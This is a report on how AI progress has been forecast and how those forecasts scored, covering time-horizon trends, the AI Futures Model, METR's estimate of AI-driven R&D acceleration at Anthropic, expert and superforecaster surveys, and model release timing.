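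The slowdown hasn't come so far. The November results fit a doubling time of about four months better than one of seven. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months immediately, models would reach a one-month time horizon in early 2028, earlier than Whitfill and colleagues forecast for a world with no compute slowdown. Their dates are therefore too late, but their estimate of how much a slowdown would delay progress could still be about right, since new training methods run on the same chips and will eventually need more of them.

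### The AI Futures Model

The most detailed forecast of this kind is the AI Futures Model, by a small group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. It combines a time-horizon trend with forecasts of compute and research labour, and accounts for AI's effect on research.

The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", a system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. In the December 2025 version, the forecasters extended METR's trend, guessed what time horizon such a system would need, and converted that horizon into effective compute. Then they worked out when a leading company would have that much. The trend slows if growth in chips, money, energy or staff slows, and speeds up if AI helps with research.

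They also allow for each doubling to be easier than the last. They reason that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such a system ever exists, the curve must at some point turn sharply upwards. Small changes in this assumption have a large effect on the forecast. At a constant four months each, ten doublings take 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months, and any number of doublings would take less than 40.

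After coding, the next skill to automate is what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. An automated coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but a company still needs someone to decide which are worth running, and it has limited compute to run them on. The second milestone is therefore a "superhuman AI researcher", whose taste equals that of the best human researcher. The model then simulates how quickly AI improves itself. Depending on the settings, the simulated AI far exceeds human ability within months or stalls until more compute arrives. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and they acknowledge that many of these values are guesses.

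Their previous model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario they published in April 2025, and put a similar coding milestone in 2027 or 2028. The December version gave 2032. Most of the change came from assuming that AI would help research less before it could do all of it, rather than from new evidence about AI. For example, research that would take six years at its normal pace takes four if AI makes it 50% faster throughout, but nearly six if the help is negligible until the end. Lifland remained very unsure, giving a 10% chance of an automated coder by 2027 and a 10% chance of one arriving after 2085.

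The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the group's newsletter (AI Futures Project, 2026). They had switched to METR's newer task collection and added recent models. The new data showed a faster trend, so they shortened their estimated doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

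No measurement shows what time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, so in August the forecasters added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. The target is easier to define than a time horizon, but the starting point rests partly on programmers' own estimates of how much faster they work, which may be too high.

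A much simpler model gave a later date. Thomas Kwa of METR cut the AI Futures Model down to eight parameters and forecast in February 2026 that AI would be able to do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. Kwa's milestone differs from an automated coder, but the gap suggests that the date is still uncertain despite the larger model's extra detail.

### When AI speeds up its own development

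The largest uncertainty in these forecasts is now whether AI is already speeding up AI research. If it is, better models lead to better research and then to still better models, and a straight line through past results will give dates that are too late. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which a small team reports on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff.

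Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate METR made using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other companies' models may be better tuned to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

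Part of the evidence comes from models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. These internal models make it much harder to argue that capabilities took a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise improved at an unchanged pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reach that conclusion. Outsiders can't check most of this, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

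A faster pace can have causes other than AI. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

This greatly surprised the AI Futures forecasters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, whose dates had been the earliest in the group, had previously put the chance of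 one before 2029 at 50%.

They reached the new dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a date in the second half of 2027, and extending the speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff gives mid-2028. They also kept only the full model's runs that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved that date later.

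The filtered result deserves less confidence than the simple extrapolations. It relies on the few runs that matched an outcome to which the model gave a very low probability, and the forecasters don't yet know why the model was wrong. All these dates also depend on METR's central estimate. If the true overall speed-up were 1.3-fold, the lower figure that METR wouldn't find surprising, and AI accounted for the same share of it, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which would be a much weaker reason to change a forecast.

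The 80% share is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling a company's pace with labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. Doubling both labour and R&D compute would also double the pace, and nearly half of the acceleration would come from compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below 50%, and that this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

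METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because experiments use compute too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, disagrees with Tadepalli and says that growth in labour has accelerated but growth in compute has not. Anthropic's records could show who is right. On Davidson's account, the pace of progress has already doubled without faster growth in compute. If Tadepalli is right, however, further acceleration will need ever more chips, and a slowdown in investment would hold it back much as Whitfill and colleagues describe.

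Even Davidson leaves open the possibility that progress will stop accelerating. Better models have supplied far more research labour than Davidson expected. That labour hasn't yet run short of compute for experiments, but it may later. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs, which research alone couldn't replace. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

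Research also involves judgement, where the evidence is weaker. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two tasks without a simple right answer from METR's November tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation is close to research taste in the AI Futures Model, so these results count against extending the coding trend to a superhuman researcher. But these are only two tasks, and the acceleration at Anthropic happened despite any weakness they reveal.

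Measures of how much individual researchers gain from AI can't be put straight into a forecast either, because a large rise in individual output can produce a much smaller rise in the pace of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that this plausibly makes them more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling labour without adding compute raises the pace of progress by only about 46%.

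### Levels, breakthroughs and release dates

Forecasters can use both methods to predict when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as a one-month time horizon, but not which company will reach it or which idea will prove decisive. Whitfill and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as growing smoothly with compute, because over many years a large number of small improvements and a few big ones average out. A forecaster in 2023 could not have used their equations to predict that reasoning models would arrive the following year.

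A capability jump is even harder to forecast this way, because a forecaster who only extends the trend will never predict a gain above it.

Release dates also depend on company decisions, which trends don't capture. The AI Futures forecasts explicitly assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't predict what anyone will be able to buy.

Forecasting from inputs can sometimes give warning of a jump, if a company is about to train a model with far more compute than the trend suggests. With Whitfill and colleagues' value for γ, training with ten times the compute and the same methods would make the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. If the time horizon normally doubles every four months, that is six months of progress at once. But the forecaster would have to know the size of the training run beforehand, and Costa found that for most closed models, companies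 don't publish enough to estimate it even afterwards.

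## Forecasts by experts and forecasters, and how they scored

Experts and experienced forecasters can use evidence that isn't in any data series, such as a rumour about a new training method, so they might predict jumps that extrapolation misses. Since 2021 several groups have collected their forecasts and checked them against results. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue, even in 2025, when many of them got capability about right.

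### Collecting and grading forecasts

In an expert survey, researchers put the same questions to many specialists, usually once. Contest organisers rank participants once the answers are known, which gives participants a reason to take care. Panel organisers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see views change. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, in which 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere answer questions every month. LEAP also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. Many individuals also publish their own predictions, often without a probability.

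Forecasts depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that gap is reasonable, because employers might take decades to adopt machines that could already do the work. But framing the question differently can also move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

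For yes-or-no questions, a common grade is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as early as it did, in July 2025. Experts gave it 8.6%. Their scores were:

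superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts thought the event nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but scored only a little better because both groups had thought it very unlikely. Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe, so someone who believes an event has a 70% chance does better on average by saying 70% than by saying 100%.

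For quantities such as a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a median and a range. Graders then check how far the median was from the result and whether the ranges were wide enough. If someone gives many 80% ranges, about four in five results should fall inside them.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In 2021, machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran an early forecasting contest on AI progress (Grey and Segerie, 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum*). The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7% in June 2022, but the best model reached about 50%.

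A larger group of 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of the 38 were about AI, three on benchmarks and one on the Olympiad. Experts had given the actual outcomes of those four an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

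The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology, so general scepticism about new technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Across all the graded questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

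Individual participants in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't clearly beat the rule. The choice of questions somewhat favoured the rule, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, expert judgement is only worth collecting if it adds something to a trend line, and it's hard to see that it did in this tournament.

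### The 2025 survey

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the forecasting project AI Digest surveyed 421 people on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, according to its *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025). The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The last row shows run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue, usually the latest month's, scaled up to a full year.

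| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

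The respondents forecast benchmark progress well. They slightly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and clearly underestimated it only on Cybench. Some who explained their Cybench forecasts thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because models that are good at hacking would bring the companies more scrutiny.

But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24%, the largest jump of the period. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked participants answered after the announcement, so two-thirds already knew about the jump. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, had answered about a week before the announcement. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having overestimated progress on practically every benchmark except FrontierMath.

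The respondents were also unusual. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their success in 2025 shows that a group with bullish views could do well at forecasting benchmarks over one year, but not that AI experts in general could.

### What the panels expected of 2026

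In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, compares 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred.

Todd's forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but some were still far too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The panel's caution is odd, because AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for a date a year earlier. Expecting fast progress to continue was evidently more useful than having more recent information.

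The panel made a similar mistake on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The benchmark's questions change over time, so scores from different periods aren't strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain why a model reached 33% five years early.

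When a survey of experts and superforecasters opened on 20 April 2026, METR's 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

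The experts' forecast for 2026, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches METR's long-run trend since 2019 and is slower than the trend since 2024. The experts expected even slower progress in later years. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2030, but at the pace they forecast for 2026, models would reach it in autumn 2027. Superforecasters said 2028. They had been more sceptical than the experts in the 2022 tournament, so they seem to have changed their minds more.

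The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of seven famous questions, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he believed that problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, would be much easier for AI than ones that need a new idea.

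Todd identifies two other mistakes, and both probably affected many forecasters. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were equally hard to gain. On the S-shaped curve that relates capability to scores, going from 2% to 4% takes about as large a gain in capability as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a model gain two points near the bottom of the curve and expects two more next year will forecast far too low a score.

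The forecasters who corrected for this sometimes corrected too little, and perhaps once too much. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's November results, at about a working week, are near the top of the January range and well below the new guess. METR had changed its tasks by then, so it remains unclear which prediction was closer.

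### Did people who underrated capability also underrate revenue?

Forecasters who misjudged AI capability often misjudged revenue too, but the two errors don't always go together. The median respondent in the 2025 survey was about right on capability but expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Cotra, whose benchmark forecasts were mostly too high, predicted $17 billion in run-rate revenue, and the result was about $30 billion. In early 2025, a small group on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* expected a FrontierMath score of 65.7%, about 25 points too high, and revenue of $16.3 billion, little more than half the eventual figure.

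One reason the forecasts were too low was an outdated starting figure. The $4.7 billion that AI Digest gave respondents included OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Most of the error, however, came from underestimating growth. Many respondents who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

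Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue run-rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) gives $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. This time the superforecasters underestimated both capability and revenue, though their revenue forecast was much closer than the panel's forecasts on mathematics.

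Contributors to the newsletter Understanding AI also published predictions for 2026. Timothy B. Lee expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $15 billion and OpenAI's to reach $30 billion, according to JLW Newsletter's *The Trajectory*. These are probably totals for the year, so comparing them directly with run-rates would exaggerate the error. But Anthropic's run-rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, and at that pace the company takes in more than $16 billion in three months. Lee's prediction that Anthropic would reach $15 billion was therefore safe, but far too low as an estimate of its revenue. Another contributor, Kai Williams, gave a 55% chance of AI completing 20-hour software tasks by the end of the year, and METR's November results exceeded that length.

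The *AI 2027* scenario also underestimated revenue. It projected a revenue run-rate of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But progress on capability and most other measures has been slower than in the scenario, at 70–90% of its pace.

Todd's capability forecasts, by contrast, were too low, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high. Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. Actual revenue will almost certainly exceed the median and may well fall within that range.

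AI companies underestimated their own growth too. According to Epoch AI, investor reports suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic was projecting four times or less. Anthropic began the year as the smaller of the two, with less than half of their combined $30 billion, so it had already more than quadrupled when it reached $65 billion by July. Companies usually budget cautiously to avoid overspending if sales fall short, so these figures may understate what managers privately expected. Even so, Anthropic was predicting extraordinary progress in AI while projecting comparatively modest growth in its sales.

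Revenue may be harder to forecast than benchmark scores, partly because the data are worse. Scores appear with nearly every new model, but most AI companies release revenue figures irregularly, so outsiders piece them together from press reports. Forecasters also can't tell from a model's score what it will cost or how many firms will adopt it.

### Company leaders and Anthropic's dated prediction

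Todd found that company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The prediction is hard to check because the answer depends on whose code is counted, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judges that the first part didn't come true. It also argues that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of progress. When AI was already writing a large part of Anthropic's code, staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster.

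Anthropic itself made a bolder forecast the same month, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone on tasks lasting weeks. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, welcomed a company giving a date but put the chance of the forecast coming true at about 6%.

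It first turned the description into criteria that people could check. Powerful AI would have to automate AI research almost completely, do nearly all the remote work in most scientific fields, and be able to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that don't require a physical presence. If AI is obviously incapable of all this at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed.

Redwood then worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, compressing the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its original length. On the resulting timeline, AI makes research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. It can do all of their work by December, and all AI research by February 2027. Redwood thought this was far too fast. METR's long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, and an 80% time horizon of three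 hours. Beating the trend by enough to meet this timeline would take the kind of breakthrough that Redwood thought happened about once a decade.

So far, progress has fallen between the two forecasts. Models passed the three-hour mark in May 2026 and had gone well beyond 16 hours by November, so Redwood's trend was too slow. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace also weakens Redwood's argument that AI would do little to speed up research this soon. But progress has been slower than Anthropic's prediction needs. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, not three to five times as fast. AI arguably already meets Anthropic's description in mathematics, but when models worked on designing AI evaluations, which is part of AI research, METR's staff found nothing useful in their output.

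Anthropic also never said how likely it thought its prediction was, so nobody can give the forecast a Brier score. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but the company has said elsewhere that powerful AI "could" arrive by then. Redwood assumed about 50%. If that's right, a miss would be only mild evidence against Anthropic's judgement, since half of all forecasts made at 50% should fail.

### Selected questions and short records

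Todd's conclusion that nearly everyone expected too little seems to conflict with another scorecard, which covers a different kind of forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The site sets out to collect the loudest public predictions, and people rarely make headlines by predicting too little. Todd mostly reviewed numerical survey questions, where a forecast can as easily be too low as too high.

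A hit rate is also hard to judge without knowing how bold the predictions were, because a forecaster can get nearly everything right by predicting only what everyone expects. For example, the State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The answers are also correlated. Scores on mathematics, coding and computer use tend to rise together when AI improves faster than expected, so a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace is likely to be wrong on all of them. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.8, four questions provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Todd's misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are therefore closer to one mistake than two. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same correlation might have made both forecasts look accurate.

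Luck can greatly affect a forecaster's score when there are few questions. The 2025 survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. The median respondent gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% for three kinds of risk, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. If OpenAI had left the third rating alone, the average would have been 0.12, a good score.

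Graders can make mistakes too. Some LEAP questions ask panellists to predict what the panel will later agree on, rather than what they think will happen. A discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows that the organisers misreported the answers to one such question and later revised their account. Cotra's forecast of a top ECI score of 169 for the end of 2026 is also hard to grade, because Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index.

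AI systems are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters on general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results consistent with a tie, as does Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin too small to be meaningful. These results don't show that AI systems forecast technical progress equally well. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to predict when scientific advances would happen. All six gave dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months. Part of this error may come from the choice of questions, which covered only advances that had happened by March 2026 and so left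 out slower ones for which a late date would have been right.

A good short-term record is little help in judging who will be right in the long run. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the graded questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risks of the coming century. The tournament's next large batch of questions is due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

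## When major models were expected, when they came and how much they added

Respondents to AI surveys usually predict what score models will reach by a fixed date. But a manager drawing up next quarter's budget wants to know how soon a much better model will be on sale. Forecasters have tried to estimate this from the gaps between past releases, from betting markets and from AI companies' announcements.

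### Gaps between large steps

Tunguz measured how often the best score on the Artificial Analysis index rises by three points or more. In data starting in November 2025, the median time between these rises was about 3.5 months, with smaller gains in between.

The simplest way to turn that gap into a forecast is to treat the waiting times as memoryless. This means that the chance of a step next month is the same whether the last one came yesterday or half a year ago. The chance of still waiting then halves every 3.5 months, so:

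chance of a step within t months = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ 3.5)

This gives an 18% chance of a large step within one month, about 45% within three months and 70% within six.

These percentages are based on very few observations. Tunguz's record covers nine and a half months, ending around mid-August 2026, which is only long enough for about three gaps with a median of 3.5 months. The chance of a step within three months would be 56% if the true median were 2.5 months and 34% if it were five months, and three gaps are too few to show which is closer to the truth.

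A capability jump is also less likely soon after the last one and more likely as the wait grows, because a laboratory that has just released its best model needs time to train and test the next. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores fits this pattern. After o1-mini in September 2024, twelve reasoning models in turn set a new record, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The median gap between records was 52 days. If the chance of a new record didn't depend on the time since the last one, that median would imply a 23% chance in any 20-day period. Only one of the twelve gaps ended in its first 20 days. Eight lasted longer than six weeks, and six of those eight ended within the next 20 days.

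The pattern isn't dependable, though. When Epoch AI took its data on 1 September, twelve weeks after Fable 5's release, no model in the table had beaten Fable 5.

Rival companies also tend to release models close together. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within 23 days in late 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new model on 5 February 2026. A company has reason to bring a launch forward when a rival has just taken the lead, though some of this may be coincidence.

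A delay at one company has a limited effect on when the next record is set, because any company can set it. Suppose three companies each have an independent 25% chance of producing a large step this quarter. The chance of at least one large step is 58%. If one company cancels its model, that chance falls to 44%.

Steps of the size Tunguz calls large are part of the trend, so they are not necessarily capability jumps. A buyer can use the median gap to estimate when a better model will arrive, but not when a model will beat the trend.

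The version of the index a forecaster uses also matters. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* summarises launch results in which GPT-6 Astra performed about as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra at 53, six points above GPT-5.6 Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. By November Astra's score appears to have been about 57, since Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) describes a cheaper model with that score as on par with it.

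In September, GPT-6 Astra was not a large step by Tunguz's definition, because it only tied with the leader. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still. The top score on the index therefore rose by more than five points in about ten weeks, in one step or several. The memoryless formula gives a little over a one-in-three chance of a large step in that time, so the rise was not very surprising.

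### Betting markets and company statements

In a betting market on a release date, a contract pays a fixed sum if the model is out by a given day. Suppose a contract that pays $1 for a release by the end of October costs 30 cents, and one for a release by the end of November costs 55 cents. Traders are therefore putting the chance of a release during November at about 25%.

The contract has to define what counts as a release, which can be difficult. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A market that closed that night could have settled as yes or no, depending on its wording.

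In some markets, people bet on the best score instead. One example is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on Manifold, where people bet play money. In March 2026, when the record was about 159, about two dozen traders put the chance of a score of 170 or more by the end of the year at 62%. In April they put it at 73%. The implied medians were about 172 in March and 174 in April, above the 170 that Epoch AI's trend line gives for 31 December.

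Epoch AI reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so unless another model beats it in December, the result will fall in the range the traders thought most likely, 170 to 175. They did well, but this is only one question, and few people bet on it. Epoch AI has also changed its method since they bet, and the market's rules allow the organiser to adjust the scores or declare the outcome ambiguous if the meaning of the scores changes.

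Companies know their own release plans better than traders do, but they change them. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and planned to release it soon after a smaller version due in January. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, dropped the plan to release o3 separately. In April he restored it, and said that o3 would come in a couple of weeks and GPT-5 in a few months. Both came roughly when he said, o3 after 12 days and GPT-5 after four months. The release of o3 was about two months later than the December plan implied.

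When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it gave no date for wider access to models that capable. It said it hoped to offer the same level of capability to all users once it had strong enough safeguards, as it recalled when it launched Fable 5 two months later. OpenAI did not say that GPT-6 Astra would be out soon until the week of its launch. A statement made that late is likely to be right, but it gives firms almost no time to plan.

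### Seven releases and the trends before them

The table compares seven releases with earlier predictions or trends. All the scores except GPT-6 Astra's come from the version of the ECI that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. For o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, the expected score comes from a straight line through the earlier record-setting reasoning models. For o1, it assumes growth of 6 points a year from o1-mini, and for GPT-6 Astra it is Epoch AI's projection. People at the time would have seen slightly different scores, because Epoch AI has recalculated them since.

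| Model and release date | Forecast made beforehand | Score expected from earlier trend | Actual score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | OpenAI predicted some results from smaller models | No earlier trend on this version | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| o1, 17 December 2024 | Slow trend only | 138.2 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3, 16 April 2025 | Altman, 4 April: in a couple of weeks | 146.0 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
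| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Altman, 4 April: in a few months | 150.5 | 150 (fixed by definition) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AI Futures forecasters: time horizon doubling every 5.5 months | 156.2 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Anthropic, April: once safeguards were ready | 161.8 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Epoch AI's trend line | 165.3 | 166 (slightly later version) |

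Only o1 clearly beat the earlier trend. The five models after it all scored within 1.3 points of the expected score, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in most of these measurements. Most of the best-known releases since 2024 were therefore about as capable as expected from a straight-line trend.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 concerned the training run itself. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company trained much smaller models, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and measured their final loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. It then fitted a curve:

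final loss = a × compute^b + c

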